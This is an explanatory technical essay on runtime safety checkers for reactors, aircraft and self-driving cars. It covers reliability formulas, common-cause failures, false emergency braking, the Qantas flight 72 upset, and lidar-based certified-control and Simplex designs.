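A valid proof that the software reset the system whenever the reading exceeded 40 would not have helped the pilots. But a safety argument of the kind Rushby recommends would have had to state the assumption that the aircraft never rolls that fast. A pilot reviewing the argument might have pointed out that an aircraft can roll that fast when it is out of control.

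## How much does a checker reduce risk, and what do false interventions cost?

Even a checker with a valid proof might enforce the wrong rule or run on a faulty processor. To estimate the risk of the whole system, engineers have to combine how often the complex component fails with how likely the checker is to miss the failure. They also have to include the harm caused by the checker's unnecessary interventions.

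### Why the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. Littlewood and Rushby describe the primary system as about 100,000 lines of software, which also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. The secondary system is hard-wired, needs no software and does much less. An event that requires a shutdown is called a demand, and the primary system's target was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000.

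Suppose the secondary system also failed on one demand in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both systems would fail together on one demand in a million. But they may not be independent, because some demands are harder than others and a hard one may cause both systems to fail.

For example, suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. If their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 1% of those demands (0.1 × 0.1), or one demand in 10,000 overall. This is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

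The general formula is

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average failure probabilities of the two systems. For any particular demand, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the probabilities that programs developed for each system would fail on it. The covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both. In the example it is 0.000099, and the product is only 0.000001. Engineers can't usually estimate the covariance for a real pair of systems.

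This explains why Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together so often. The teams worked separately, but they all had to handle the same difficult inputs. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, reports that designers have largely abandoned the idea of reaching very low failure rates by having several versions vote.

A second channel can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Knight and Leveson also found considerable benefits on average, and that Airbus's diverse flight-control software has flown for many years, apparently without a critical failure. But an assessor can't work out from an average benefit how much a particular pair of programs gains.

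### A channel that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by estimating the probability that the simpler channel has any fault at all, rather than how often it fails. They call a fault-free channel perfect, meaning that it never fails, however long it runs. A claim of perfection is plausible for something as simple as Sizewell B's secondary system, but not for 100,000 lines of software.

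A finished program either has a fault or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby define the probability of imperfection over all the programs that comparable teams might have built for the same job with the same methods. It is the share of these programs that have a fault.

Their argument has three steps, with A as the complex channel and B as the simple one:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
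2. If B is perfect, it never fails. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives, and the demand doesn't change this. Learning that B is imperfect therefore doesn't alter the chance that A fails on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

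If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. This is the same figure that was wrong before, but it now depends on a much stronger claim about B. If B were known to fail once in 1,000 demands, its probability of imperfection would be 1, and the bound would be no better than A's own failure rate of one in 1,000.

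The result is an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. In practice, a faulty checker would probably still catch many of A's failures.

Engineers can measure A's failure probability by testing it on realistic demands, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about one in 10,000. No test can measure the share of imagined programs that have a fault, so the figure for B is an expert's degree of belief, based on B's simplicity and the evidence for its correctness. Littlewood and Rushby consider one in 1,000 plausible for a small, formally verified channel, but this is a judgement about how often verified programs still have faults, and they give no experiment to confirm it. A single failure of B in final testing would disprove the claim that it is perfect.

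An assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be linked. Suppose she can't tell whether the company that built both is careful or careless. If it is careful, both probabilities are one in 10,000, and if it is careless, both are 19 in 10,000. If she considers the two cases equally likely, each probability averages one in 1,000. But their product averages 1.8 in a million, almost twice the one in a million she would get by multiplying the averages.

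### The limit set by common causes

Littlewood and Rushby put all such links into a third number, *C*, the probability that some fault affects both channels. The most likely candidate is a mistake in the requirements that both teams worked from. They assume the worst, which is that with such a fault the system is certain to fail:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

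The last two probabilities now assume that there is no common fault. With *C* at one in 100,000 and the others at one in 1,000, the result is

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Common causes account for about 90% of this. Improving the channels barely helps, as the second and third rows below show:

| A fails | B is imperfect | Common cause | System fails, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
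| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.01 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.001 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.2 in 100,000 |

The value of *C* comes from professional caution. Assessors in Britain commonly reject any claim below about one in 10,000 or 100,000, because they always have some doubt about the requirements. Guidance for Britain's civil nuclear industry recommends a limit of one in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

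Without *C*, the third row would give one in 100 million, which is close to what aircraft and railways need. Littlewood and Rushby say this gap could mean either that their method isn't suitable for systems that need such high reliability, or that people should be sceptical of anyone who claims it. They note that the A340's fuel emergency over the Netherlands was essentially a common-cause failure, which favours the second interpretation. In either case, once a checker is reasonably good, engineers reduce the risk more by examining what it shares with the complex component than by improving the checker's proof.

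### Checkers that run continuously

Sizewell B's protection systems act only when a demand arrives, but a car's planner is in control all the time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give a separate limit for monitored systems, as a rate per hour:

missed hazards per hour ≤ *M*₁ + *F* × *P*₁

*F* is the rate at which the planner breaks the safety rule, and *P*₁ is the probability that the checker is imperfect at detecting these violations. *M*₁ is the rate of missed hazards caused by equipment that the planner and checker share.

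Suppose the planner breaks the stopping rule once in 10,000 hours and the checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these gives one missed hazard in 10 million hours. If both rely on a radar that dangerously fails to detect a vehicle once in a million hours, the total rises to 1.1 missed hazards per million hours, almost all of them due to the radar. The formula also covers only detection, so engineers must add the chance that the fallback fails after the checker triggers it.

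Aircraft need far lower failure rates. Rushby explains the familiar target of one failure in a billion hours using the example of a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If such an aircraft can fail catastrophically in 100 ways, and none is to happen in the fleet's lifetime, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours. With the same checker, the complex component would have to fail no more than once in a million hours to meet that target, even if the two failed independently.

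The limit on false interventions looks similar:

false interventions per hour ≤ *M*₂ + *G* × *P*₂

Here *P*₂ is the probability that the checker is imperfect in this respect, *G* is how often an imperfect checker would intervene falsely, and *M*₂ covers shared equipment. The planner's failure rate doesn't appear because a checker that brakes wrongly can cause harm by itself, in any of the 36,000 control cycles in an hour. Wrongly failing to intervene causes harm only if the planner makes a dangerous mistake at that moment.

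Littlewood and Rushby therefore set a much stricter standard for false interventions. A one-in-1,000 chance that the checker is imperfect is low enough to greatly reduce missed hazards, but for false interventions they suggest one in a million unless the consequences are mild. Testing can justify a less strict standard. If tests show that even an imperfect checker would intervene falsely no more than once in 1,000 hours, a one-in-1,000 chance of imperfection gives at most one false intervention per million hours, apart from those caused by shared equipment.

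A checker can also cause harm while working exactly as specified. For example, the electronics on American Airlines Flight 903 treated a real roll as faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby don't think the idea of perfection applies to a rule for recognising faulty data, because such a rule is a model of the world and can only be more or less accurate. The rule's error rate adds to the program's. They suggest that the designers of the electronics should have made the trigger stricter and the response less drastic.

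### When a checker does net harm

To compare the two kinds of error, engineers need the cost of each. Let *c*₁ be the cost of a missed hazard and *c*₂ the cost of a false intervention. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for total risk multiplies each cost by the corresponding rate and adds the results. It follows that a checker does net harm when

*c*₂ × (false interventions per hour) > *c*₁ × (dangerous failures prevented per hour)

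Suppose the planner alone would cause one crash in 100,000 hours, the checker prevents nearly all of these, and one false stop in 50 causes an equally bad crash. The checker then reduces crashes overall only if it makes fewer than about 50 false stops per 100,000 hours, or one every 2,000 hours. For someone who drives an hour a day, that is one false stop every five and a half years.

If a new version of the planner is ten times safer, the break-even point moves to one false stop every 20,000 hours. A checker that brakes falsely every 5,000 hours would be worthwhile with the old planner but harmful with the new one. A gentler response makes more frequent false interventions acceptable. If only one in 500 caused a crash, the break-even point with the new planner would return to one false intervention every 2,000 hours.

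### False emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking is a common checker on the roads, and the complex component it checks is a human driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several of these systems for braking when nothing was in the way.

The largest of these cases began in February 2022. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints and six crashes among about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs. By April 2024, the investigation covered around 3 million cars, and Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related to the alleged defect. Honda suggested some customers might not have understood the system's limitations. Many customers said dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or told them it was normal.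 A separate NHTSA investigation, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, covers 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries.

In the larger case, there was one crash for every 61 complaints. This is close to the one in 50 assumed above, but drivers who crash are probably more likely to complain than those who are only startled, so the true share of false stops that lead to a crash is probably lower. The reports also give no rate per mile, and many false stops must go unreported.

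These figures allow a rough test for net harm. Forty-seven crashes among 3 million cars is about one for every 64,000 cars. If false stops caused only those crashes, and they were as serious as the ones the system prevents, the system would do net harm only if it prevented fewer than one crash per 64,000 cars over the same years. Even if false stops caused ten times as many crashes, preventing one per 6,400 cars would offset them. Drivers run into the vehicle in front so often that a working system almost certainly prevents more than that. False braking still causes harm, and a regulator can reasonably require a manufacturer to fix it.

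Automatic braking may have a worse balance of benefit and harm in heavy trucks, because a sudden stop is more dangerous in a heavier vehicle. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes an investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks, with 24 reports of crashes, 13 of injuries and one of a death, and a 2026 recall of more than 6,000 Paccar trucks. The Paccar software didn't save the radar's settings correctly and used a mounting position too far to the left, so the trucks could brake for slow or stationary objects in the next lane. Paccar estimated that the fault affected only 0.1% of the trucks, and had no reports of injuries. Proving the braking program correct would not have prevented this fault if the proof assumed that the radar's position was right.

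Soon after the recall, NHTSA delayed a requirement for emergency braking on new passenger vehicles by two years, because the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

NHTSA treated a milder case differently. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that it closed an investigation of nearly 695,000 Teslas after software updates. Reports of phantom braking had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour and never stopped completely, and that NHTSA considered the danger low. The braking came from cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance software, not from emergency braking, so removing a checker doesn't eliminate false braking.

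### Qantas flight 72

A checker can reduce false interventions by waiting for a second reading. Suppose a radar reports an obstacle that isn't there in one control cycle out of 10,000, at random. At ten cycles a second, a checker that braked after a single report would brake falsely 3.6 times an hour. One that waited for two reports in a row would do so about once in 2,800 hours. Waiting delays braking by 0.1 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels two metres. But this works only if the errors are random. A steel plate in the road reflects the radar in every cycle, and a faulty sensor may repeat its errors in an unexpected pattern.

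Such a pattern got past a filter on 7 October 2008 aboard Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how functions that protect the aircraft from stalling and pitching up pushed its nose down suddenly.

A wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too high. When this angle appeared too high, the A330's flight-control computers lowered the nose, whatever the pilots commanded. This protection did a similar job to a separate checker, but it was part of the main computers.

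Three sensor units measured the angle. For most quantities, the computers used the middle of the three values, which ignores a single wild reading. For this angle they averaged units 1 and 2, because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on one side of the aircraft and could both be wrong if it flew slightly sideways. The computers handled disagreements as follows:

- If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
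- If a unit kept disagreeing for more than a second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
- After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next readings from the units still in use without first comparing them.

Unit 1 began sending false values in short spikes. About two minutes later, one spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when it ended. The computers averaged the false reading of 50.6 degrees with the correct reading of 2.3 and got about 26. Two protective functions responded together and moved the elevators, the surfaces that control pitch, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on pitch. The aircraft's movement threw most of the people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve of the injured people were seriously hurt.

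Airbus had introduced the flaw while fixing another problem found in flight tests. Nobody involved knew of a unit that had sent repeated spikes, so nobody tested for them. The ATSB thinks the designers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining every kind of input, especially at the end of the 1.2-second wait. Airbus later redesigned the calculation.

This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB calculates a rate of less than 3.6 per 100 million hours, within the limit of 10 per 100 million for failures of this severity. But one event is weak evidence for so low a rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 17 per 100 million, which is above the limit.

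Even so, the protection would have done net harm only if it had prevented less than one comparable accident in 28 million hours. The ATSB doesn't count the stalls that the protection prevented, but a stall can destroy an airliner and kill everyone aboard. The designers had also limited the damage a false intervention could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after a high reading had lasted two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a faulty unit. The other function was inactive at landing speeds.

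### Permissive checkers and the temptation to override

Designers can also reduce false interventions by making the checker more precise. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a trade-off between simplicity and permissiveness, which is the share of safe behaviour that a checker allows. A simple checker puts a wide margin around every obstacle because this is easy to calculate. If the margin is 50 centimetres, a car 1.9 metres wide can't enter an alley 2.7 metres wide and has to take a longer route, although it would fit with 40 centimetres to spare on each side.

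To allow the car into the alley, the checker would need a more precise outline of the car, its steering error and the exact positions of the walls. The extra code to handle this information needs the same rigorous development as the rest of the checker. The more permissive checker rejects fewer safe commands, but its complexity makes it more likely to contain a fault, so it is harder to believe that it might be perfect.

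Letting the planner overrule a simple checker can prevent some false interventions, because the planner has better information and can often tell a steel plate from a van. But if the planner mistakes a van for a steel plate, it will cancel braking that would have prevented a crash. In the earlier example, the planner broke the stopping rule once in 10,000 hours, and the checker reduced this to one missed hazard in 10 million hours, leaving aside the shared radar. If the planner wrongly overruled the checker in half of the cases where it broke the rule, the rate would rise to one missed hazard in 20,000 hours. Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that a planner that can overrule the checker is critical to safety and needs the same assurance as the checker, which removes a main reason for having a separate checker.

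A planner can have this power even if nobody meant to give it an override. In one flawed design, the safety system takes over only when the planner reports a fault or stops sending a regular "heartbeat" signal, but a timer can keep sending that signal after much of the planner's software has crashed. In another flawed design, the checker covers only some of the safety rules, so the car depends on the planner for the rest. Health checks don't solve this, because a planner can pass one and still be unsafe by design.

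Koopman, Kane and Black suggest that engineers look for such weaknesses by imagining that the planner, with its own sensors and actuators, knows every detail of the design and is trying to do as much harm as possible. If it could succeed, the engineers have to develop it as a safety-critical component. Anyone who argues that the planner is unlikely to behave this way needs strong evidence.

For a car, this test is hard to pass even with a perfect checker and no override. A malicious planner could repeatedly command full throttle towards the vehicle ahead, and the checker would correctly brake hard each time, even with traffic close behind. To rule this out, engineers would have to make the fallback safe wherever the planner can trigger it, or show that the planner will rarely trigger it.

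## Can a checker judge what the sensors report?

The car's stopping rule uses the distance to the nearest obstacle, which no proof can supply. The hardest objection to safety kernels for vehicles is that a checker that gets this distance from a learned perception system inherits that system's errors, however thoroughly engineers have verified the checker itself.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) criticizes Simplex for relying on outside software to interpret the sensor data, which makes the perception software part of the trusted base. This is reasonable if the controller is the hardest part of the system to get right. In a self-driving car, however, perception is more complicated than control and makes more mistakes. Engineers also can't easily verify it, because nobody can write down the correct output for every image.

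They could instead give the checker its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues considered this and concluded that such a checker could have only two of three properties:

- It is simple enough to verify.
- It is tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the planner's command is unsafe.
- It is sensitive, meaning that it prevents collisions in a wide range of typical conditions.

A checker that brakes whenever a few laser readings show something close will brake for snowflakes, but one that waits until a tenth of the readings are close will miss a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the view. Telling the two apart requires a more complex program, which is harder to verify. Jackson and colleagues find the same conflict in existing systems. Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a collision. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive, but only because it uses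 the car's full perception software.

### A detector with a known limit

Perception Simplex, developed by a group led from the University of Illinois, keeps the simple detector and accepts that it will sometimes brake unnecessarily. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe how it works. The car has a lidar, which sends out laser beams and measures how far each travels before something reflects it. A conventional program with no learned parts groups neighbouring readings into obstacles. The group had previously proved that this program always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

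*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the program's settings. The required height increases with distance because the beams spread out, so fewer of them hit a distant obstacle.

This limit implies a safe speed. The car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.3 metres, values chosen here for illustration. With the brakes from the earlier example, which take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 6 m/s², the limits are:

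| Height of obstacle | Certain detection within | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 10 m | 35 km/h |
| 1 m | 35 m | 70 km/h |
| 2.5 m | 110 m | 127 km/h |

Engineers therefore have to choose the lowest obstacle the car must never hit, and that choice sets the car's top speed. The delay between lidar readings also lowers the top speed. In the group's simulations, the lidar took two readings a second, so an obstacle could come within range just after a reading. This can delay the response by up to half a second, which reduces the limit for a one-metre obstacle from 70 to 60 km/h.

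The detector establishes only that an obstacle exists, not what it is. An earlier paper from the group, *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022), presents this as an advantage. Many neural networks detect and classify objects in one step, so uncertainty about an object's class can cause the network to miss the object. If the car only has to stop, the detector doesn't need to distinguish a van from a skip. The paper also requires every program in the checker to come with a list of what it can do, what it guarantees and the conditions under which the guarantee holds. The checker monitors those conditions while the car is driving and has to respond if one fails.

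In Perception Simplex, the checker brakes to a full stop if the planner misses an obstacle that the detector has found. The checker has no information about lanes, so it may also stop for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, the system is verifiable and sensitive but not very tolerant.

The proof covers only some hazards. It assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, though it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues therefore suggest using the method on motorways, where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. They describe crossing traffic as an open problem, so the guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who might step off the kerb, although the detector may well see her.

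### Evidence from the planner

Jackson and colleagues take a different approach, which they call certified control. The planner must send each command with evidence that it is safe. The checker tests this evidence but does no perception of its own. If the evidence is missing or inadequate, the checker blocks the command or replaces it with a safer one.

A small checker works when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in Knight's "reversal check" of the coil currents. A label such as "open road" can't be checked that way, so certified control has the planner supply something easier to test.

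Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the planner wants to continue. At that speed it needs 37.3 metres to stop. The planner selects a set of lidar readings, arranged in horizontal rows across the lane, and the checker tests three conditions:

- **Distance:** every reading is at least 37.3 metres away.
- **Spread:** the readings reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from the bottom of the space the car needs to the top.
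- **Density:** no gap between neighbouring readings exceeds a set size, such as 30 centimetres.

Each reading is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam before the point of reflection. If the beams in a row are no more than 30 centimetres apart, any wider obstacle that crosses the row must block at least one of them, and the reading from that beam would be too short to pass the distance test. A row could cover a lane 3.6 metres wide with as few as 11 readings. An obstacle could still fit between two rows, so the vertical spacing sets the minimum height of the obstacles that the test is sure to detect.

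The planner's task is much harder than the checker's. In snow, it has to identify which of thousands of readings come from snowflakes and exclude them. The checker doesn't need information about how the planner did this. If the planner misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and excludes the branch's readings too, the evidence will have a gap and fail the density test.

The planner could also invent readings. To prevent this, the sensor signs its data digitally, in a way that the checker can verify but the planner can't forge. Jackson and colleagues found that signing and verifying 100 lidar readings took 1.4 milliseconds using a secret shared by the sensor and the checker, and about half a second using a standard public-key method. In that half second, a car at 20 m/s would travel 10 metres.

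Wan and colleagues allow the planner to supply information to the checker only if the checker's guarantee holds whatever the planner sends. Their example of a violation is a checker that skips its test when the planner reports high confidence. Certified control meets the condition if the lidar readings are accurate, because the planner can choose which readings to send but can't make a blocked lane pass the test. A signature identifies the sensor that produced a reading but doesn't guarantee that the reading is correct, and a planner that can choose among thousands of readings might happen to choose inaccurate ones.

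### Trials with lidar and lane lines

Jackson and colleagues tested the lidar check on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The planner filtered out the confetti, and the checker accepted the remaining readings as evidence of a clear lane. The researchers then hung plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the planner so that it wrongly filtered out the cables as snow. The checker rejected the evidence and prevented the car from driving on.

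The checker had 32 lines of code, while the planner's part of the task, including libraries, had 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that a slightly modified version of the checker's code tests the conditions correctly. They also used an automatic solver to confirm the argument about gaps for rows of up to 100 readings. The planner contained no machine learning, so the difference in size would be much greater in a real car.

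The lidar limits what the check can rule out. Chow, Richmond and colleagues calculate these limits for one choice of gap in *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the work. A lane that passed the check could still contain an obstacle up to 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, and up to 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance they give for 70 miles per hour. At that distance, the check would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. As with Perception Simplex, the limit grows with distance because the beams spread out. A smaller gap would help, but the planner would have to send more readings and the checker would need more time.

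The check can miss a tall, thin pole at any distance if the pole fits between the sensor readings. It also can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, so it will stop the car for both.

Lane lines are harder to check than empty space, which a laser beam can confirm. They are a social convention, so no physical measurement shows that a white stripe marks the edge of a lane. The planner sends the checker a signed camera image and two curves that estimate the lane's edges. The checker first tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on an American freeway. It then uses conventional image processing to look for bright edges along the curves.

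Jackson and colleagues ran this check on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system that finds lanes with a neural network. The check caught several errors, although openpilot corrected each one on its own within a few seconds. The check also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the markings. On a laptop, each check took 0.18 seconds on average, which is too slow for a production car. On the model car, the checker rejected every false lane line the researchers made with coloured tape.

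In an image, a strip of sunlight along a concrete barrier can look like a painted line, and Jackson and colleagues suspect that this caused a Tesla to steer towards a barrier. They therefore added a test that uses lidar to confirm that the line lies on the ground. The camera couldn't distinguish tape on a raised platform from a line on the floor, but the lidar test correctly rejected it. However, the checker relied on the planner's calculation of where the ground was, so that calculation became part of the trusted base. Jackson and colleagues hope to fix this by having the planner supply evidence about the ground too.

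They also tested the signed images against four deliberately faulty planners, which sent wrong lane lines, altered images, old images or nothing. The checker caught all four. It accepts only images less than 0.8 seconds old and stops the car if no evidence arrives in that time. A car at 20 m/s travels 16 metres in 0.8 seconds, so a real car would need a shorter limit or a larger margin.

These trials show that a small checker can judge some of the planner's perception, but they give no rates of missed hazards or false interventions. False interventions could be a serious problem, because a bug that prevents the planner from assembling good evidence will stop the car on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable when stopping is safe, but admit it is more of a problem when stopping is risky. Certified control also needs a planner that can produce evidence for its decisions,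 and a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may be unable to do so.

### A second attempt and borrowed lane lines

Synergistic Simplex is an attempt to make Perception Simplex more tolerant by letting the planner and the checker exchange information in both directions.

When the checker rejects a command, it tells the planner why, for example by giving the position of the obstacle that the planner missed. The planner then makes a second attempt. If the new command passes the test, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback brakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that this is safe under three conditions:

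- The checker's test never passes an unsafe command.
- The car starts in a recoverable state, and the fallback can always keep it in one.
- The checker is operating within the limits for which engineers verified it.

The proof is short because every command that reaches the brakes or motor has either passed the test or come from the fallback. The first condition is essential because, if the test makes random errors, repeated tries can eventually get an unsafe command past it.

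The checker also uses the planner's lane lines, which come from a neural network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores those farther away. Safety standards normally forbid a checker to use unverified information of this kind. Bansal and colleagues ask when it could be safe, by drawing a diagram of which parts of the car's software depend on which others. They distinguish three cases:

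| Where the borrowed information comes from | May the checker use it? |
|---|---|
| A part with no path to or from the planner's obstacle detector, such as lane detection | Yes |
| A part that feeds the planner's obstacle detector, such as a program that cleans up the sensor data | No, because one fault could blind both detectors |
| A part that uses the planner's obstacle detector's output | Excluded, because it would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover |

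If the lane lines meet this condition, the car stays safe when only obstacle detection fails. Bansal and colleagues argue that assuming correct lane lines is like assuming working brakes, because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger whatever the checker does.

The comparison is less convincing when both kinds of perception fail. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 20% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time if the checker doesn't intervene, and a lane error misleads the checker half the time. If both errors occur, the paper's formulas give a crash probability of 92% without a checker, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex. In this example, Synergistic Simplex nearly triples the chance of a crash compared with Perception Simplex, although the paper describes the added risk as marginal.

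How much this matters depends on how often both parts fail at once. The condition requires only that neither part uses the other's output. In the experiment, both outputs came from one learned driving system using the same camera and lidar, so low sun or heavy rain could well disturb both. Littlewood and Rushby warned about this covariance, which a diagram of dependencies doesn't show.

Bansal and colleagues measured the gains in simulation, with clear weather, a parked obstacle and no traffic. To make the planner miss the obstacle, they replayed commands that it had given on an empty road. They ran each design ten times in each situation:

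| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: crashes | Obstacle in the next lane: routes finished | Average time when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane lines only) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No design hit the obstacle in the next lane, so the borrowed lane lines prevented most of the unnecessary stops without causing a crash. However, ten runs without a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of up to 26%, so the case for safety depends on the proof and its assumptions. The simulations also assumed correct lane lines, so they did not test the main new risk, which is that the lines are wrong.

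The second attempt used a different simulator because the planner in the first simulator couldn't accept instructions from the checker. With an obstacle in its lane, the car finished 29 of 39 routes instead of stopping. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car was close enough to the obstacle to trigger the brakes. Nobody has yet shown both exchanges working together in one car.

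### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also estimate when learned perception is unreliable, as EASA's discriminator for images does. Bansal and colleagues mention two other lines of research. Kendall and Gal separate uncertainty caused by noisy data, such as a pedestrian blurred by fog, from uncertainty caused by a lack of relevant training, such as when a network first encounters a horse-drawn cart. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks for the same task and use the spread of their answers to measure uncertainty.

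Such a monitor produces a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but causes more false interventions. For example, if a monitor flags 95% of the images that the network misreads and 1% of those it reads correctly, it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour at ten images a second.

The monitor raises false alarms too often to be used to trigger hard braking. The break-even point in the earlier example was one false stop every 2,000 hours, or one per 72 million images. Engineers could raise the threshold until false alarms are that rare, but the monitor would then miss far more than 5% of the errors. Requiring several alarms in a row or responding more gently could help here too.

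The rate of false alarms is fairly easy to measure. If the images were independent, 216 million correctly read images with no false alarms would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 72 million. Collecting that many would take 6,000 hours of driving, or 60 hours for each of 100 cars.

Missed hazards are much harder to measure because engineers need examples of images that the network misreads. If the monitor flagged all of 300 such images, engineers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar errors. But it is meant to catch conditions that nobody anticipated, and nobody can collect a representative sample of those. The monitor may also share the network's blind spots if both learned from the same images.

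*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes Kaczmarek's method for using such measurements. The method treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with a known delay and known rates of missed hazards and false alarms, and calculates a limit on the risk of failure over a given period. The calculation is valid only if errors are random and occur at a stable rate. This is plausible for familiar roads and weather, but a new kind of vehicle or a snowstorm could change the rate without warning. So although a learned monitor can reduce accidents, its measured error rates can't support the kind of guarantee the lidar detector gives within its limits.

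### When two situations look the same

No checker, learned or otherwise, can separate two situations if the sensors report the same thing in both. Wan and colleagues turn this into a precise limit. Take two situations in which the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other, such as driving on towards a paper bag or a rock of the same size. Three numbers describe how well a checker handles them:

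- The risk, *α*, limits the chance that the checker's permitted set contains an unsafe action when the object is a rock.
- The uselessness, *β*, limits the chance that it refuses to let the car drive on when the object is a bag.
- The distinguishability, *δ*, measures how different the sensor data are in the two situations. It is the largest difference in probability that any test of the data could show. It is 0 if the data look the same and 1 if some test can always tell them apart.

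Their theorem says that

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

The proof takes three steps:

1. With a bag ahead, the checker lets the car drive on with a probability of at least 1 − *β*.
2. The checker decides only from the sensor data and perhaps its own random numbers. The probability that it lets the car drive on can therefore differ between the two situations by at most *δ*.
3. With a rock ahead, it lets the car drive on with a probability of at least 1 − *β* − *δ*. This is an unsafe decision, so *α* must be at least that large.

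If a bag and a rock look identical to the sensors, *δ* is 0, and a checker that permits driving on for 90% of bags also permits it for at least 90% of rocks. If a camera raises *δ* to 0.6, the share of rocks for which the checker permits driving on can fall to 30% but no lower. For the checker to permit driving on for 90% of bags but only one rock in 1,000, *δ* must be at least 0.899.

More readings may help, but only if each one carries some information. Wan and colleagues show that when the readings have independent, bell-shaped errors, *δ* after *T* readings is at most √*T*/2 times the real difference between the two situations, measured in units of the sensor's typical error. If that difference is zero, *δ* stays at zero however many readings there are. If it is a tenth of the error, *δ* can't reach 0.9 in fewer than 324 readings, which take more than 32 seconds at ten readings a second.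 A car has far less time than that before it reaches the object.

The theorem doesn't mean that cars can't be safe with imperfect sensors. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to live with the ambiguity:

- Engineers can rule out one of the situations in advance, for example by using the car only on roads where fences keep rocks away.
- The checker can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, such as approaching slowly enough to stop.
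- If no such action exists, the fallback takes over.

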